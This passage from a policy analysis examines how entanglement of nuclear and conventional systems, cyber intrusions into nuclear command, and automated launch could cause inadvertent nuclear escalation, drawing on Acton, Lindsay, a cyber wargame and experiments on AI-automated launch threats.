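The Russian team, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, thought that even a local conventional war could quickly become a global nuclear one. They said Russian strategists underestimated this danger by expecting any decision to use nuclear weapons to be deliberate and rational. They doubted that an American conventional attack could disarm Russia, although Russia's leaders had long feared one. They expected both sides to leave early-warning satellites alone in a conventional war but could not be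 certain. If Russia lost its own, it might begin preparing its missiles for launch, but under standard procedures it would probably not fire them until ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed.

Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, called the risks real and growing, but less serious than many foreigners believed. Most Chinese experts fully trusted China's no-first-use pledge, and some suspected that Americans talked about escalation to obstruct China's military modernization. Some had also argued that China should destroy American early-warning satellites in a conventional war so that its regional missiles could get through. This is the example above with China in Russia's place, and it suggests q should not be tiny. But Zhao and Li thought the United States probably overestimated how likely China was to use anti-satellite weapons, so it might attack those weapons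 too early.

Acton concluded that inadvertent escalation is more likely when leaders think it improbable. Such leaders do little to prevent it in peacetime, and in war they tend to read hostile intent into ambiguous events.

### Kroenig and Massa's objections

Even badly frightened leaders might not use nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma. A state that fears for its nuclear weapons can negotiate, surrender, fight on conventionally, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. Firing first at an opponent that can retaliate invites the attack the state was trying to avoid. A limited strike would not help much either, because the threat of further strikes is weak if the opponent can destroy the remaining weapons.

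They add that the target would often have too little time to fire first. A bomber flying at 1,000 km/h and detected 100 km away arrives in six minutes. In that time, the target would have to identify the aircraft, reach its leaders, get a decision and launch. States also used or threatened to use dual-capable weapons, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and no one chose nuclear escalation.

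These are good reasons to doubt that entanglement would lead directly to a deliberate nuclear strike. But Acton, too, expects nuclear threats and precautions to come before nuclear use. Several of Kroenig and Massa's alternatives, such as moving missiles and putting bombers on alert, are precautions that Acton fears an opponent would misread. Kroenig and Massa accept that raising alert levels or delegating launch authority could plausibly increase the risk of an accident.

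Their evidence also concerns weapons more than command systems. Bahney and Péczeli agree that major powers have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation, but they see threats to shared command systems as the main danger. An attack on satellites could last for days, unlike a bomber's six-minute approach.

A more recent case gives Kroenig and Massa some support. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to see the damage as preparation for a nuclear attack than it would have had if the United States had caused it.

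### Why states mix nuclear and conventional systems

Cost is one reason countries don't separate their nuclear and conventional systems. The Soviet Union put nuclear and conventional forces at the same bases to save money and simplify administration, and a second American command system reserved for nuclear operations would be very expensive. Separation might not be possible for warning sensors, since they cannot tell whether an incoming dual-capable missile has a nuclear warhead. Acton accepts both points but says the United States could keep shared systems and make them harder to disable.

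Mixing nuclear and conventional roles also makes forces more flexible, because the same bomber can fly either kind of mission. But as Bahney and Péczeli observe, such a force needs a command network that handles both, and that network becomes a target early in a conventional war.

Some states also value the protection that mixing nuclear and conventional forces can provide. According to Zhao and Li, China did not mix its forces for this purpose, but it has found that an enemy may hesitate to strike conventional missiles that it might mistake for nuclear ones. The protection depends on that hesitation, but all three countries' war plans call for attacks on command systems that may be dual-use.

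Kroenig and Massa argue that dual-capable missiles can be stabilizing because an attacker attempting a disarming strike has to find and destroy more targets. This may well be true of China's large missile force, but the argument does not apply to warning satellites, which are so few that destroying one or two could make a large difference.

### Spreading the sensors

Acton proposed putting 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites with other purposes, as the United States did with communications equipment during the Cold War. Each sensor would be less capable, but the network could lose many before it failed. Disabling two satellites would remove about 7% of a network of thirty, compared with a third of a network of six. In the example, Russia would gain less from a small attack, and the United States would have less reason to fear a surprise attack or the closing of the damage-limitation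 window.

The American system is moving slowly in this direction. Its core is still the Space-Based Infrared System, whose sixth and last satellite was launched in 2022. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program in September 2026, while it was still preparing to field their successors. The first launch of the next generation had already slipped to 2026, according to *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025).

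The Space Development Agency is building a separate satellite network in low orbit. *York delivers 21 satellites for Space Development Agency launch* (Albon, 2025) described plans for 126 satellites to carry data and 28 to detect and track missiles. Launches resumed in July 2026 after a pause, starting with the one reported in *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military’s New Missile Warning/Tracking System* (Scully, 2026). That month, the agency ordered 36 more tracking satellites for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence programme, in deals worth up to $1.75 billion, according to *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026).

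The new satellites will serve missile defence as well as warning, so an enemy will still have a reason to attack them in a conventional war. Hays and Mineiro also worry that the agencies buying them may not give nuclear command the priority it needs.

Dispersal offers less protection against a nuclear explosion in space, because the radiation could disable many satellites in low orbit. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Has Nuclear Satellite Ready for Launch by End of 2026* reported a Western intelligence assessment that Russia had developed a satellite carrying a nuclear warhead. *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024* (Zoria, 2026) cites German media reports that German intelligence and the German military both think a launch could come in December.

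Russia has a much smaller warning constellation. In 2021 Bahney and Péczeli counted three infrared satellites launched since 2010 and wrote that the modernization of Russia's radar network seemed nearly complete. Russia has since stopped telling the United Nations about the military satellites it launches, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026), so outsiders have one less source of information about them.

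Hays and Mineiro wrote in 2024 that China has deployed its first early-warning satellites and may be moving towards launch on warning. This weakens part of Kroenig and Massa's case, which cited China's lack of a robust warning system as a reason to doubt that it would fire early. Better sensors could help China recognize a false alarm, but they also give an enemy a new dual-use target.

### Reducing the risk

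Acton's first remedy is to make military planners and civilian leaders aware of the danger. In the calculation, officers who learn that they would often lose the satellites in a conventional war might raise q from 3% to 30%, which lowers the probability they assign to a coming nuclear attack from 38% to 6%. But they would then react more slowly to a real attack. Planners could also learn how their own attacks might look to the other side.

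Acton wants one senior Pentagon official, probably the under secretary of defense for policy, to make sure war plans, equipment purchases and crisis decisions take escalation into account. The United States could do this without other countries' agreement. Changing war plans would be harder. More NATO troops near the Baltic states, for instance, would reduce the need to strike Russian command systems early, but Russia would see them as a provocation.

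Acton suggests a cooperative ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, to protect the high orbits used by the most important warning and communication satellites. Armed forces would have less confidence in a weapon they had never tested at that height. Acton and colleagues also raise the idea of banning dedicated anti-satellite weapons altogether, though missile-defence interceptors that can hit satellites would remain.

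In April 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, and 37 other countries had made similar pledges by October 2023. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for a halt to such tests. China and Russia voted against it. The resolution does not cover lasers or jammers, which can disable a satellite without destroying it.

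## How cyber threats to nuclear command create pressure to act early

A cyberattack on a radar, unlike a missile strike, might leave no sign until the crew needed the radar. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argued that a nuclear-armed state could therefore come to fear an attack that nobody had launched.

Cyber operations also put pressure on the attacker to act early. An exploit, a technique that uses a software flaw to enter or disrupt a computer system, stops working once the defender fixes the flaw. The attacker may therefore want to act before it loses its secret access, just as the defender may want to act before it loses the use of its weapons.

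### Fear of an attack that leaves no trace

Acton doubts that any cyberattack could disable a nuclear command system permanently. Given time, a state could find other ways to send its orders, some of them without electronics. At best an attack would be a "pause button" that delayed a launch. Nuclear-armed states probably have several overlapping systems, so the delay would be longer for some forces than for others. Even a short pause could help an attacker that used the time to destroy missiles on the ground. The retaliation would also be less coordinated and so somewhat easier for missile defences to handle.

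A defender's reaction to a cyber attack on its nuclear command depends on what it believes the attack could do, and opinions differ even within one country. Alexey Arbatov and his Russian colleagues wrote in 2017 that the command systems of strategic nuclear forces were isolated and probably not vulnerable. In 2016, another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole system.

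A false missile warning is disproved when no missiles arrive. A state that doubts it could detect a cyberattack can't rule one out the same way, because its networks would look normal whether or not it was under attack. Suppose officers think there is a 5% chance that an enemy is attacking their command network. If they would notice an attack 95% of the time and they notice nothing, their estimate falls to about 0.3%. If they would notice only 10% of the time, it falls only to about 4.5%.

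The absence of any sign of an attack never raises the belief that one is under way, so the fear must start from something else, such as the enemy's reputation for skill. But a malfunction alarms the doubtful officers much more than the confident ones. Suppose a communications link now fails, and such a failure has a 50% chance of happening during an attack and a 5% chance otherwise. The confident officers' belief rises to about 3%, and the doubtful officers' to about 32%. Under the decision rule given earlier, 32% is far too low to justify nuclear use, but it might be enough for a government to disperse its missiles. Acton adds that operators may be tempted to blame hackers if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible for the failure.

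### Misreading a real intrusion

Acton describes three ways a state could misread a real intrusion. One is to mistake espionage for an attack. Each side in a crisis has good reason to watch the other's nuclear forces, if only for signs that it is preparing to launch, and hacking may reveal things that satellites cannot. The target may need longer to work out what a piece of malware does than its leaders have to decide. Even if the leaders are sure that the malware only collects information, they know that their defences failed, whereas a state that hides its missiles from satellites seldom learns whether the camouflage worked. They may also fear that the enemy will use the information to find and destroy their missiles.

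Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) examined this problem in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* by comparing leaders' views and organizational practices in the United States and China. They concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed", though they acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence that cyber capabilities change how conflicts between states develop.

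Malware could also spread further than its makers intended, so a state that attacks only its enemy's conventional networks might still infect a nuclear one. Military planners can estimate how likely a bomb is to miss and hit a neighboring building, but they rarely know an enemy's networks well enough to estimate as reliably where malware will spread. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and conventional and nuclear networks might connect through them.

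Finally, a state could blame its opponent for a third party's operation. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. China, Russia and North Korea all have reason to enter American nuclear networks today, so in a crisis with one of them the United States might blame the wrong country. Acton accepts that doubt about who was responsible might also make the response more restrained.

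The same discovery would alarm China and Russia, which already fear a disarming strike, more than the United States. But the United States could still take it as a sign that nuclear use was coming, which would be another case of misinterpreted warning.

### Access that an attacker cannot reveal

A state can parade its missiles to deter an enemy, but if it reveals a cyber exploit, the enemy will fix the flaw. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) calls this the "cyber commitment problem". Suppose one state has secretly found a way to delay its rival's missiles, so it feels safer and takes a harder line in a crisis. The rival believes its deterrent is intact, so it does not back down either. The first state cannot correct that belief without revealing the exploit and losing its advantage.

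During the Cold War, the United States had a secret programme, Canopy Wing, for disrupting Soviet command systems. *Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay, 2020) recounts that the Soviets learned of it through a spy in NATO and changed their communications procedures. The programme did not deter the Soviets while it was secret, and it lost some of its value once they knew about it.

This pressure to act early depends on how quickly the attacker expects to lose access. If the chance of losing it is h each week, the chance of still having it after n weeks is (1 − h)^n. At 2% a week, waiting one more week carries little risk. But a government that expects war will probably search its networks harder and change how they work, so h may rise sharply just when the attacker is deciding what to do.

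Few states may ever have such access to a nuclear command network. Lindsay stresses how hard it is to enter one remotely and control it without anyone noticing. Most cyber operations also need tools built for a particular target, which the attacker cannot fully test in advance.

### A wargame with 580 players

Because researchers have no set of real attacks on NC3 to study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) uses a wargame played between 2018 and 2020 by 580 people in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least fifteen years' professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces.

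The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit against the neighbour's NC3 and told some that the neighbour had an exploit against their own. In both cases, they told teams that the attack would probably succeed and would stop nuclear launches for an unknown time.

| What the team had | Teams in first / second crisis | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
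| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 / 26 | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 27 / 24 | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 / 23 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28 / 24 | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. Judging by the percentages, about eight teams did in the second, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits had made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that all eight were among the 50 teams that had one. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, but eight teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

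Teams that knew they were vulnerable tended to hold back. No team's plan linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to fear about its own networks, and some players said they had avoided nuclear use because they doubted their weapons would work. Teams with an exploit were much bolder. In the second crisis, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Over 30% of teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many teams combined the cyberattack with air strikes or other operations against the neighbour's nuclear weapons.

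Schneider and colleagues concluded that overconfidence in one's own exploits was the greater danger, but they also worried about how some vulnerable teams tried to protect themselves. One team authorized lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and others chose automatic launch.

This result counts against the idea that vulnerability alone drives states to strike first. It is weaker evidence about the mistaken conclusions Acton describes, because the game included no unexplained malfunctions or ambiguous malware. The teams also led a state as strong as its neighbour, with nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, whereas Acton worries most about states that already fear a disarming attack. The two accounts agree about predelegation. The teams readily attacked NC3, but no opponent responded. In a real crisis, one side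 could attack with confidence, and the other could discover the attack and become alarmed in the way Acton describes.

The exploit was designed as a worst case. Schneider and colleagues consider such a powerful tool unlikely unless a state has a highly centralized command system with few backups. Real leaders might have less reason to be confident, but some teams invented an exploit for themselves, which suggests that confidence does not require much evidence.

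### Central hubs and scattered sensors

Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger depends on how a state builds its nuclear command network. If all information passes through a few large hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure that disabling one will do serious damage, which may tempt it to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an attacker might target them for conventional reasons and escalate inadvertently. A network with many small parts and many routes between them is harder to disable, but if it mixes nuclear and conventional work, its complexity makes accidents more likely.

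Her argument complicates two of the remedies in the previous section. Separating nuclear from conventional systems reduces misunderstandings, but it also lets an attacker identify which network to hit. Spreading warning sensors over many satellites protects the sensors, but their data may still go to a few processing centres.

Schneider considers attacks that undermine people's trust in their data both more likely and more dangerous than attacks that shut a system down. Officers who find that some of their information is false may stop believing the rest, and if their forces are already on alert, confusion could lead to an accidental launch. This is a theory about networks whose details are mostly secret. Schneider also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, which is some evidence against the theory.

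### From vulnerable communications to automatic launch

A state that fears losing contact with its nuclear forces may let them act on their own. Acton warns that such a state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized launches, or predelegate launch authority to the many junior officers who can order a launch without electronic communications. Those officers could then mistake an ordinary communications failure for the attack they had orders to answer. The United States no longer predelegates launch authority.

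The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear command with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

Human judgement mattered in a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983, when the satellite warning system showed a handful of American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not believe that the United States would start a war with so few, and the ground radars showed nothing. He decided that the alert was false and did not report it as an attack. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had triggered it.

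Scharre uses the Petrov case to argue for keeping people in nuclear decisions, because Petrov understood what a mistake would mean, while a machine would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. The argument is good, but the case doesn't settle it. A program that required confirmation from radar would also have held its fire, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done with the warning. Petrov had a second source of information and was willing to doubt the first, but a person can also trust a computer too much, as did the Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado.

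*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) argues that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, which gives states a reason to automate besides fear of losing contact. A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be irrational. That would not stop a computer, so a leader who hands over the decision to one may seem more committed.

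*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments on whether automating nuclear launch makes a threat more believable and the other side more willing to back down. Each used a hypothetical scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the British public, automation raised respondents' estimate of the chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points and the share strongly opposed to intervening from 10.9% to 20%. In a second public sample of about 1,060, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

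The third experiment involved 117 British members of parliament. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support intervention when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters.

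The respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system existed and was switched on, without revealing how it worked. It would also have to accept the risk that the system might fail or be hacked. A state that automated launch because it feared cyberattacks on its communications would give hackers a more dangerous target.

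### Commitments to human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe this understanding as informal. The understanding does not cover the software that detects an attack or advises a president, and a launch decision by a commander with predelegated authority would still count as human control. Britain and France have also made some kind of public commitment, but Russia has not.

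Presidents Trump and Xi may have reached a broader understanding in November 2026, when they discussed AI in Shenzhen, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. It is therefore unclear what "involved" would require, or whether China understands it the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty with more nuclear-armed states, though they think verifying compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible.

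### Whether AI shortens the life of exploits

AI can now help attackers find and use software flaws, and help defenders fix them. According to a 2026 article in IT Brief New Zealand, a flaw an attacker might once have kept secret for months could now come to light much sooner, so attackers have reason to use it quickly. Google Cloud expects attackers to use AI to discover new flaws while defenders use it to harden existing software. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

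None of this evidence comes from nuclear command systems. Outside researchers cannot scan secret military code, and armed forces may take a long time to install fixes. But the United States has been replacing analogue parts of its NC3 with digital ones, which may make experience with civilian software more relevant.

If AI did make exploits against NC3 shorter-lived, fewer states would enter a crisis with a working one. For example, if the weekly chance of losing access rose from 2% to 10%, an attacker's chance of still having it after 26 weeks would fall from about 59% to 6%. States that still had a working exploit would be in more of a hurry to use it, though the wargame suggests that they might hold back if they doubted it still worked. Frequent repairs could also cause more malfunctions, and a worried defender might mistake some of these for sabotage.

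### Restraint and norms

States can reduce some of these risks without an agreement. Acton proposes that only the president be allowed to approve an American cyber operation that directly affects another country's nuclear forces or command systems. He also recommends that planners offer an alternative that leaves those systems alone, and that specialists in how foreign leaders think help judge the danger. A state could stop tracking its own mobile missiles after they disperse, so that a hacker would find no record of where they were. American missile submarines already work this way, because only the crew knows where the submarine is.

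Backup systems also help by letting a defender wait longer before acting and by making an attacker less sure of success. Lindsay recommends telling potential enemies about them, because backups can't deter an attacker who doesn't know they exist.

Acton's more ambitious idea is for two countries to agree not to conduct any cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or command systems. Inspectors could not verify the agreement in the usual way, but each side would search its own networks and could respond in kind if it found an intruder. That threat might discourage violations in peacetime, but carrying it out in a crisis would leave both countries with hackers in their nuclear systems.

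In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal intellectual property for its companies. Three years later, American counterintelligence officials reported less Chinese cyber activity than before the agreement. Acton takes this as evidence that norms can change behaviour even when compliance is imperfect. But stolen trade secrets are worth much less to a government than a chance to delay a nuclear attack. Lindsay thinks cyber arms control is not credible, because states would have to promise not to deceive in a field that depends on deception.

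The wargame is another reason for doubt, since most teams with an exploit used it once the crisis became severe. The two sides would also have to decide whether the agreement covered dual-use systems, which each has reason to attack in a conventional war. Acton suggests a smaller first step, in which governments could assure one another that only a head of state or government can authorize a cyber operation against another country's nuclear command, including its dual-use networks.
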